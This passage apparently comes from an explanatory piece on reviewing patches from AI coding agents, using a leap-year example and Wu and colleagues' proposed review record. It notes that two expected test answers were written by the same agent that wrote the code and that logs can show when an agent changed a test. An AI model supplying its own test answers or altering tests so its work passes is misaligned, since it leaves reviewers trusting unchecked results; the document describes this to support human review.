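| Which behaviour they cover | One year of each of the four kinds in the calendar. Nothing else in the program. |
| Where the expected answers came from, and what they share with the code | For 2023 and 2024, from earlier tests. For 1900 and 2000, from the agent that wrote the code. The user's report mentions only 2100. |
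| What actually ran | All four tests, once, on the branch merged with main. None skipped. Workflow file unchanged. |
| Who judged the result, and how | Nobody compared the edited answers with a calendar. Undecided. |

Two of the entries look excellent, because the tests cover every kind of year and CI ran them properly. Wu and colleagues warn against combining the parts into a score, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Here the third entry is enough to delay the merge, and it shows the reviewer which two answers need checking.

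Software could fill in much of this. GitHub lists the person who requested the work as co-author of the agent's commits, signs the commits so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, and links each one to a log of the session. The logs can show when the agent changed a test. They help less with the third and fifth parts, where somebody has to find out whether an answer came from the specification and whether anyone checked it.

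For a disputed result, Wu and colleagues would also keep the counterexample, the requirement it violates, any disagreement among the reviewers, and the cases that nobody could decide. They suggest recording how many candidate patches the agent tried and what the checking cost. They acknowledge that no one has yet tested whether the record improves merge decisions or saves reviewers time. They also have not measured whether two people would fill it in the same way for the same change.
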